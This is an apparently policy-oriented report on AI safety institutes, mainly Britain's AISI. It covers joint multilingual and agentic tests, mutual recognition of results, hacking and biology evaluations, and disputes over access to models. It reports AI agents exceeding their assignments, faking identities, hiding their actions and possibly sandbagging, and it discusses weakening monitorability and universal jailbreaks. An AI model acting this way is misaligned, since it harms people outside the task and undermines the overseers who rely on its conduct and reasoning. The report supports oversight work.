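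In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that human markers accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English. The models were weakest against jailbreaking attempts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, results in English were worse than in several other languages.

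The AI marker disagreed with the human markers about 19% of the time in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often gave credit for a warning and overlooked the harmful advice that came with it. One model, asked whether a named man's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test, explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and only then mentioned legal and ethical issues. The AI marker accepted this answer, but the human marker did not. An institute that relied on automatic marking would have thought the models safer than they were.

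The third exercise, completed in mid-2025, was about AI agents, and again the United States did not take part. Singapore led tests of whether two agents would commit fraud or leak private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The two agents behaved acceptably in about 46% and 23% of cases on average, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). These rates don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete one. The two AI markers disagreed with people more than before, in 15% to 41% of cases depending on the language and the marker. The human markers sometimes disagreed with each other too, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

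Canada's institute noticed that agents which began a harmful task in English often finished it, while in Farsi they often got stuck halfway. It concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not more careful, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A good safety score in one language may therefore not hold for the next version of the model.

Britain led a separate set of hacking tests, which Australia and the AI Office also ran. The tests used two open models and 119 puzzles, many of which the models could not solve, and varied one setting at a time. Neither changing the instructions nor doubling the amount of text an agent could process made much difference. However, the test setup had faults. One puzzle told the agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when it was named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found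 signs of problems like missing files or broken connections in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Such faults can make a model look less dangerous than it is, which is a worse error in a safety test than making it look more dangerous.

The write-up itself contains a mistake. Its detailed results show that greater randomness in the answers hurt Model E, but its list of key findings names Model F instead. Readers need the detailed results to spot the mistake, so a minister who received only the key findings would miss it.

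The members learned a lot about method from these exercises, but the exercises tested cooperation less than the number of participants suggests. Singapore ran most of the tests in the second and third exercises, while the other members translated prompts and marked answers. Only a few institutes tested the same model side by side. None of the reports describes a joint test of an unreleased model, where governments would most need to trust each other's results.

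The members have since turned some of these lessons into advice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of agreement, including that testers should state their aim in advance, report uncertainty, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. The members could not agree on how flexible report templates should be, or how much testers should disclose. In July they completed their first guidance document, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best. The guidance is voluntary and meant for independent evaluators.

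### What would make it an institute

Britain coordinates the Network, which has no secretariat of its own. The officials who organise its meetings work for the British government, whereas CERN's staff work for CERN itself. If Britain lost interest, another member would have to take over, and the months the Network spent without a leader in 2025 suggest that this could take a while.

Pooled money would help most with expensive work. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks and expertise in Kiswahili to the third exercise, but it could hardly afford a biology laboratory. At present, each member can do only what its own government pays for. With a common fund, the members could pay whichever institute was best at a job, and Kenya would have a say in choosing the job. Burnham has offered other countries AISI's help, which could give them some of the same benefits, though Britain would decide whom to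 help.

Access to models is harder to share, because companies give it to particular governments. AISI has tested several models before release under its own arrangements with developers, which give Canada or Japan no right to see the same models. An international institute would need either an agreement with each company covering all members, or the companies' consent for members to share information with each other.

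The July guidance is a start towards a common protocol, but a protocol would have to be much more specific, fixing the questions, the number of attempts, the effort put into instructions and the way of marking. In the first joint test, a setting in Singapore's software initially gave the model a lower mathematics score there than in Britain and the United States. If a score above 93% on some dangerous skill obliged a developer to add safeguards, scores like these would require them in Britain and the United States but not in Singapore.

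### One test instead of ten

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results as its own. Suppose a developer has finished a new model, and all ten members want to know whether it could help a beginner make a biological weapon. For each full test, the developer's engineers spend 30 working days setting up secure access and answering questions. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Ten tests would take 300 days. If Britain does the only full test, and the other nine members each need two days of the engineers' time for follow-up questions, the total falls to 48 days.

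This saving makes all ten countries depend on the British test. If that test has a one in five chance of missing a real danger, they all run that risk together. Two institutes working separately would both miss the danger only once in 25 times if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice they would share some blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller. A second test is still worth having for the most serious risks. Two full tests and eight short reviews would take 76 days of the engineers' time, about a quarter of the original 300.

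The Network should choose who does the testing, so that developers can't shop around for the easiest institute. The other nine would also need good reasons to rely on the result. First, the testing institute should have already matched its partners' results on a model they have all examined. Second, the report should identify the exact version of the model and which safeguards were switched on, and the recognition should lapse if the developer substantially changes either. Finally, the partners should be able to read the records of individual attempts, which is how the three institutes found their mistake in 2024.

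Each country would still need its own tests where language or law matters. For instance, when Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers, it found that some requests meant to be illegal were legal in Canada. The arrangement would work best for biology, chemistry and hacking.

Governments already do something like this for chemicals. Since 1981 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and quality rules. Each country still makes its own decisions, so one can ban a pesticide that another allows. The AI Office could take part on the same terms, using a British test as evidence without letting Britain decide whether a company had broken European law.

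Confidentiality is a bigger problem for AI. The records that would persuade the other nine contain the test questions, the model's most dangerous answers and the developer's secrets. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold details such as weapons data and successful jailbreaks. That is sensible advice for publication, but a government can't check a result without the withheld details. Britain could send all nine a summary and let a few vetted scientists from each country read the full records in a secure room in London. The developer would have to agree, and it might trust Canada's scientists but object to another country's. An arrangement for computer security products has a similar limit. More than 30 countries recognise each other's certificates, but in most cases only for the less demanding levels of testing.

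Recognition also depends on who produced the result. In February 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses the US centre, said the centre would continue to advocate American interests in the Network (NIST 2026). That is normal for a government body, but France might hesitate to accept the centre's verdict on an American company's model, especially if the White House can influence what the centre reports. In return, the Americans would have to trust foreign verdicts on their own companies' models. A smaller arrangement between, say, Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore would be easier to start, and the United States could join later.

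For now, even perfect mutual recognition of tests would save developers little, because most of the institutes cannot require a test. A developer that doesn't want to spend 300 days on ten tests can turn down nine of the institutes. If several countries made testing compulsory, mutual recognition would become much more valuable to companies, and they would have their own reason to help the institutes agree on a method.

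## What has Britain's institute done, and how good is its evidence?

If several countries agreed to rely on one institute's tests, Britain's AI Security Institute would be a natural choice. It calls itself the largest government team in the world for AI safety and security. Its tests are good evidence of what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do something, but much weaker evidence of how often it would do harm in ordinary use or whether its developer would hold it back.

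### Money and people

AISI's funding of about £66 million a year and the £240 million it was granted in 2025 are probably much the same money. The government's 2025 spending plans covered three years of day-to-day spending and four years of investment, and £240 million comes to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four. The £120 million in the October 2026 Budget is extra, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread it over three years, AISI would have roughly £106 million a year.

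Ministers also quote larger sums that pay for other things. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* puts the Budget's total at £500 million, but that includes AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, has £100 million of its own.

AI companies spend far more than AISI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, one researcher would spend $8.4 million a year, and AISI's whole budget before the increase would have paid for about ten such researchers. AISI needs far less, but its tests now involve agents that work for hours, and the cost of those tests will grow too.

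The AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a "startup in the government", has advertised salaries of between £65,000 and £145,000 for most researchers, including a technical allowance on top of civil service pay. That is generous for a government job but modest for a leading AI company.

Its place in government is less clear. AISI's own website puts it in the science department, while the government's web page on AISI puts it in the Cabinet Office. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Because AISI cannot compel companies, it depends on public trust and should answer MPs more quickly.

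### Paying for research on alignment

AISI also funds outside researchers, with more than £15 million in grants by its own count. Its best-known scheme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million from AISI, its Canadian counterpart and several partners, including Anthropic and Amazon. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had reached £27 million, and the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries.

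This work matters because testers can find that a model disobeys instructions without learning how to stop it. A public funder can also back ideas that would take too long to develop for a company trying to launch a product. But Anthropic and OpenAI now give money to a scheme run by AISI, which tests their models. The sums are too small to buy much influence, and AISI has other funders, but it would be safer if companies paid into a fund that AISI did not manage.

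AISI also gives away some of its software. Testers elsewhere can use Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, and in June 2026 AISI released more of the code behind its tests. Anyone with the necessary skills can therefore check some of its methods, even when it keeps the test questions secret.

### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's most difficult hacking test, called Zero Energy, illustrates how an evaluation works. The testers first choose a risk, and hacking was an obvious choice because it is among the most immediate threats to national security. They then design a task. Here, an AI agent must break into the computer network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the simulation, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulation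 had to be secure because an agent that escaped might attack a real network.

Testers also need a human baseline, which is an idea of how well a person would do. Without one, a minister cannot tell whether a model has solved a trivial task or one that few experts could manage. For an earlier 32-step attack simulation, AISI estimated that an expert would need roughly 14 to 20 hours, though the true figure could be quite different.

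Next the developer provides the model. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave AISI a version without the safeguards that normally stop it from helping with attacks. This lets the testers assess what the model can do separately from whether an ordinary user could get it to do that. If AISI tested only the protected version, a low score might mean either that the model lacked the skill or that it refused.

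The testers then give the agent its goal, some software tools and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They record everything it does. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. For a long attack, testers can count completed steps as well as outright successes, so two models that both fail can still get different scores. They also need to check the records for faults in the test itself, like the misnamed file in the International Network's hacking puzzles.

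Finally, AISI reports its findings so that the developer can fix weaknesses and ministers and security officials can prepare. AISI gave Andy Burnham the Zero Energy results before he spoke to MPs on 30 November 2026, and published them the next day.

### How good are the models at hacking?

AISI's clearest evidence of AI progress comes from giving successive models the same test, a 32-step simulation that starts with exploring a company's network and ends with taking it over. In a March 2026 paper, AISI compared seven models with equal token budgets. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Giving the models ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59%, so a model's score depends partly on how much the tester spends.

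In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded more often in May. The first three successes prove that the model can complete the steps, but ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%.

AISI had expected Zero Energy to last for months, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time, and GPT-6 Astra also succeeded. AISI's researchers said that both models had carried out original and experimental security research on their own, and that they had not seen this before. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that how fast AI moves compared with governments keeps her up at night. She has some reason to worry, because a test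 that took five months to build was beaten in five hours.

AISI also tracks how long a task a model can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In 2025 this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every eight months makes the tasks almost three times as long after a year, while doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long. The upward trend is well established, but its exact speed is less certain, because a few recent models can change the estimate a lot and there are few very long tasks to test them on.

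AISI calls its Zero Energy hacking results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than the testers managed to get out of them. That is fair as a description of the models' skill, but the results may overstate the danger to a real company, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

If an attack like this succeeded only one time in ten, ten attempts at $50 each would cost $500 and have a 65% chance of at least one success. But on a real network, the failed attempts might alert the defenders. AISI could learn more by repeating the test against a human security team, though that would be slower and more expensive.

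Safeguards on the leading models also offer only temporary protection. The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a dangerous skill that appears in a closed model may be available to anyone within about half a year. Models with similar scores on the institute's tasks may not be equally good at everything an attacker needs, but defenders should probably plan for the shorter delay.

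### Biology, self-copying and persuasion

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overview of two years of testing. Some of the report's main measurements had risen steeply.

| Test | Success two years earlier | Success in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% | Over 40% |
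| Tests of skills needed for self-copying | Under 5% | Over 60% |

The results in the last row sound the most alarming and need the most careful interpretation. The tests meas
 separate skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, in controlled environments. AISI judged that the models would probably fail to copy themselves in the real world, partly because they struggled to get new computers and keep access to them. It had no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself unprompted.

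AISI's biology results raise a similar problem, because a person with a good plan still has to carry it out. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without training were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had an AI model as if they had only the internet. AISI checked this in a real laboratory. It also found that models were much better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong.

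A randomised trial by other researchers, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested that part with 153 novices who worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Together, the two sets of results suggest that AI had removed part of the barrier by 2025, but that practical skill still mattered a great deal. Newer models may help more.

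AISI could run far larger experiments on persuasion, because volunteers can safely argue with a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which AISI researchers wrote with university colleagues, describes experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after talking to a model. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to each person had much less effect. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

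This is some of AISI's strongest evidence, since it comes from real people and a very large sample. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most voters will not do, so the experiment cannot predict how much AI would change an election. A June 2026 preprint by AISI and Oxford researchers, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, measured behaviour as well as opinions. In it, AI models were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money.

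### When agents do what nobody asked

The tests above mostly measure what a model can do when told to. AISI also studies what agents do on their own initiative. In July 2026 it ran agents 122 times with live internet access. The following month, Eastern Eye reported that AI systems in recent AISI tests had attempted cyber-attacks, created fake identities and hidden what they had done, all without instruction.

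A sample of 122 runs can show that a behaviour exists, but it can't reliably rule one out. If an agent did something harmful once in every 200 runs, a 122-run test would miss it more than half the time. A company whose agents did a million tasks a day would see it about 5,000 times daily.

In September AISI reported on simulated tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It attacked them by tampering with software they relied on.

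A more capable model might score higher on this test only because it can finish an attack that a weaker model would abandon, so the increase does not prove that GPT-6 Astra was more inclined to exceed its instructions. Testers would have to count attempted as well as completed attacks to separate inclination from ability.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret than their skill. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual to avoid trouble, or worse if it infers that no real people would be harmed. Skill tests are less vulnerable, because a model cannot solve Zero Energy by pretending. It could still hide a skill by failing on purpose, so a success is stronger evidence that a model has a skill than a failure is that it lacks one.

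Realistic tests reduce this problem, but an institute that gives agents real tools may cause some of the harm it is trying to prevent. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) acknowledges that one of the recent incidents in which AI agents misbehaved happened during the institute's own testing. An institute running such tests needs the same containment it would expect of a company.

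The same 2 December publication also covers monitoring. Developers often use one AI model to watch another, reading both its actions and its written reasoning about what to do next. This works only if the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is really planning. AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. This is a serious concern for developers who rely on it, because they would probably not notice the monitor's failures until something else went wrong.

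### What changed after AISI's findings

AISI has had its clearest effect on safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways to get round protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and used others to train its filters. Anthropic said the same month that AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had responded by restructuring its defences instead of blocking only that method.

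Safeguards have become stronger overall. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the science department (DSIT), recorded that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. Some of this must be due to the companies' own work, and AISI thinks that differences between companies usually reflect how much effort each one makes. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. A delay of several hours may discourage a casual user but not a determined group.

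It is much harder to find a release that a developer delayed or cancelled because of AISI. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale about two weeks before AISI published the Zero Energy results. The company said that the public version had tighter safeguards and that wider access required extra security checks. AISI's testing may have encouraged these precautions, but OpenAI could have decided on them anyway. AISI has little leverage if a company disagrees. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that two companies might stop sharing new models with it at all.

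Ministers and security officials have responded more visibly. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. Ministers then wrote to business leaders (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). In *AI cyber threats* (2026), Kendall and Jarvis warned that AI models could now do work that used to require rare expertise.

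After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, told organisations to reassess their defences at once. It advised them to assume that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were out of date and to disconnect from the internet any system that didn't need it. Peter Haigh, a senior official there, said the advice was more urgent but not new. This seems a reasonable use of AISI's evidence, because precautions against hacking are worth taking even if the simulated attack overstates the danger.

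### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's leaders made a broader claim than any single test could support. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They thought this had brought recursive self-improvement "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also thought AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them on the current course, though they remained "highly uncertain".

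The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that AISI's directors drew on their own three years of research and on data from Anthropic, OpenAI and independent research organisations. It said that Claude, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of research tasks at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of the company's research, but Anthropic had not yet seen a new model developed without people.

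The average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, using the agents in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

These figures come from the companies themselves, as de Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude led. OpenAI's figures measure how much its staff use agents, not how much research that use produces, and OpenAI does not have to pay its own public prices. The companies also have reasons to overstate or understate the pace of automation, since rapid automation may impress investors but also invite regulation.

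Other figures from OpenAI are more mixed. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and did well at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks connected with running models. OpenAI said people were still central to developing AI.

Even if the figures are accurate, research would not speed up in proportion to them. If a research project had 100 equally long tasks that people did one after another, and AI did 26 of them instantly, the project would take 74% as long, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 instantly, research would go ten times as fast. Most of the speedup therefore comes from automating the last tasks, and a few that AI cannot do can prevent it. The true gain could be larger, because the example leaves out additional experiments that agents make possible.

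De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results might slow development. They did not claim to know when development would speed up, or by how much, but thought it could happen as early as 2027. Anthropic was similarly cautious in *When AI builds itself*, calling recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" but saying it could arrive before most institutions were ready.

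The more persuasive part of the warning applies even without full automation, and even if people still choose every research project. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. A mistake that those systems miss could then affect the next model, which may help to build and check the one after that. AISI has found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes missed mistakes more likely because the checkers would have less reliable evidence.

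AISI's directors also raised the problem of models that companies use internally and may never release. A government that tests models only just before release would learn about these late or not at all. AISI plans to propose voluntary standards for monitoring and for openness about automated research.

Their claim about safety methods rests more on AISI's own work. They wrote that existing methods had "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The first part is well founded, because AISI has broken through the safeguards of every system it has tested. The lack of evidence doesn't show that current methods will fail, but a developer that wants to build a much more capable system should be the one to produce evidence that they will work.

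Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and put the subject at the top of his plans for Britain's year leading the G20. AI had seemed largely peripheral to him when he took office in July, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. But the letter reached him days after a cyber-attack, apparently carried out with AI's help, shut down online benefits services for millions of people. He might have paid AISI's warning less attention without the attack.

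## How does Britain get to test models built abroad?

AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release only because OpenAI agreed to provide it. No British law requires developers to do this. In September 2026 AISI did not get access to a new Anthropic model, and news reports then said the White House wanted British testers to wait until American officials had finished their own tests. How much Britain loses in such a dispute depends on the kind of access its testers normally have.

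### What testers can see

At a minimum, testers can pay for an account on the public product, as anyone can, and find out what ordinary customers can make the model do. But when the model refuses a request, they often can't tell whether it could have done what they asked. The company may also close their account, because a test request for weapons advice looks much like a real one.

Testing a version without safeguards settles much of this. Suppose it completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks, while the public version completes 5. The safeguards are stopping most misuse, but the model still has the skill, and a good jailbreak might raise the public version's score to 50. Testers therefore want both versions, and ideally a description of the safeguards, so they can attack weak points instead of guessing how the system works.

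Customers often see only a summary of a model's written reasoning, partly because rivals could train their own models on the full text. If an agent attacks a computer outside its assignment, the full reasoning may show whether it misread its instructions or understood and ignored them. It may also show that the agent suspected it was being tested, although AISI's work suggests that this kind of evidence is becoming less reliable.

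Testers who have the weights can do far more. They can look for internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also train the model a little further on a task it seems bad at. If its score jumps after a handful of examples, it probably had most of the skill already. They can run secret test questions on their own machines, where the developer can't read them. Companies rarely hand over the weights of a closed model, because anyone who stole them from AISI would have the whole product. As a compromise, a company can let testers run agreed experiments on its servers.

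Testers need a company's records and staff to learn how it uses its models internally, because even the weights don't reveal this. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI promised four private evaluators access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. AISI was not one of the four. One of them, Apollo Research, will see which behaviour OpenAI flagged and how it intervened, to judge whether OpenAI would notice a model secretly working against it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised another outside evaluator "wide-ranging access" in September.

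The length of access matters too. GPT-6.2 Astra finished AISI's hardest hacking test in about five hours, but the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks. If a company gives testers only five days, they cannot run a trial that long, whatever else it lets them see.

### Promises and memoranda

Britain's access began with promises three companies made in June 2023. That October Sunak said companies had already trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models". The following year the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the MPs considered this a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley and asked the next government to name any that had refused access.

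The government has since said little about this access. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Ministers have been more open about good news. In June one told the Lords that AISI was among only a handful of organisations to get two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

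Some of the arrangements are in writing. When the UK government (2025) renamed AISI, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and the company promised to keep working with AISI on evaluations. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by the American company Alphabet, signed a memorandum with AISI in December 2025 on joint safety research, for which the company shares its models and data. Either side can normally withdraw from such a memorandum.

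The British and American governments signed a memorandum in April 2024 under which their AI safety institutes would share information, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a public model. Later that year the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The companies had to agree to this, because a memorandum between governments could not oblige them to hand anything over.

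### The dispute of autumn 2026

Washington had been tightening its control over new models for months. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing of a jailbreak, and Anthropic cut off all users, including American ones. Two weeks later the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The White House also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. The Office of the National Cyber Director was one of the two offices that made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source.

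On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it for testing, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model (IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, adding that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access, but did not publicly explain why AISI had to wait.

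A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Two unnamed people told Politico that the request came from the National Cyber Director's office. The next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Officially, the British government said only that AISI still worked closely with the American government and both companies. There is therefore good evidence that the request was made, but it is less certain that this was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

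*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official told Politico this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Both can be true if American testers had already finished with it. In that case Britain was being asked to test after the Americans, which could still leave it no time to test before release. An American executive order asks developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If the Americans take all 30 days, AISI has ten days to test a model finished 40 days before its release and no time to test one finished 30 days before.

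The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026)). The next day Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat at Cabinet, said Britain had worked with the Americans and the companies to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said AISI was evaluating the latest generation, but the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. When Bloomberg asked whether the access would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026)).

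OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra to AISI before releasing it in November, which is better evidence than the speech. The situation with Anthropic is less clear, because Narayan did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between two newspaper reports. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph published its story.

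### Could Britain make its access safer without a law?

In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Several remedies would not need legislation.

Britain could ask the US government to promise in writing that AISI will get each model on the same day as the US centre, and that officials will give notice before suspending access. The Commerce Department has already exempted named organisations from export controls on one model, so it could exempt AISI in advance. The US would also gain, because AISI has far more money than the US centre and the two bodies could share the work. But the reported request came from a White House office, so a promise from the centre would be worth little unless the White House backed it, and even then a president could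 withdraw it overnight.

If the Americans mainly fear leaks, AISI's staff could test the model on the developer's premises, using the company's machines and taking away only their results. AISI would find it harder to keep its test questions secret there. Testing in California would not necessarily avoid export controls, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. AISI also needs to convince developers that its own tests are secure, and on 1 October it described changes it had made to its testing environment and the work that remained.

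AISI needs no permission to test open-weight models. It can train them further, examine their internal activity and develop methods to use later on closed models. Washington's new review process does not cover open-weight models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). But AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. A government that relied on them would learn of a new danger months after the first company had built a model that posed it. Their developers could also stop publishing weights.

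AISI could also test closed models after release. Companies can quickly repair or withdraw a closed model, unlike an open model that people have already downloaded, so a late warning is still useful. But AISI could not do this with a model like Mythos 5.1, which was never on general sale. Companies now need the American government to approve the partners who receive such models, according to two unnamed people cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, though the White House calls the scheme voluntary. Britain might therefore have to negotiate even to buy access to these models.

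Ministers could refuse to buy a model for public services until AISI has tested it. Under a milder proposal from Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI would help set testing requirements for AI in critical infrastructure, and certified British firms would do the tests. A buying rule might persuade a reluctant company, but few companies would defy the White House to keep a British contract.

Australia may give companies another reason to cooperate, because its government plans to make independent evaluation of frontier models compulsory. A parliamentary committee has suggested that developers who train models abroad could comply through the network of safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). If AISI did some of those tests, companies would need to give it access to satisfy Australian law. The plan is not yet law, though, and only an agreement with Washington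 would directly address a refusal by the White House. In the meantime, AISI would still be useful for its work on open and released models.

### Does AISI go easy on the companies?

A company that dislikes AISI's findings can stop sending it models, so AISI has a reason to be gentle. When it published its first test results in May 2024, it identified the five models only by colours. The government's silence about access also protects companies that turn AISI away, because MPs can't tell a refusal from a confidential test. AISI had just gone without access to an important model when its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote his September letter. In it he praised the "trusted relationships" that let AISI test such models, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported.

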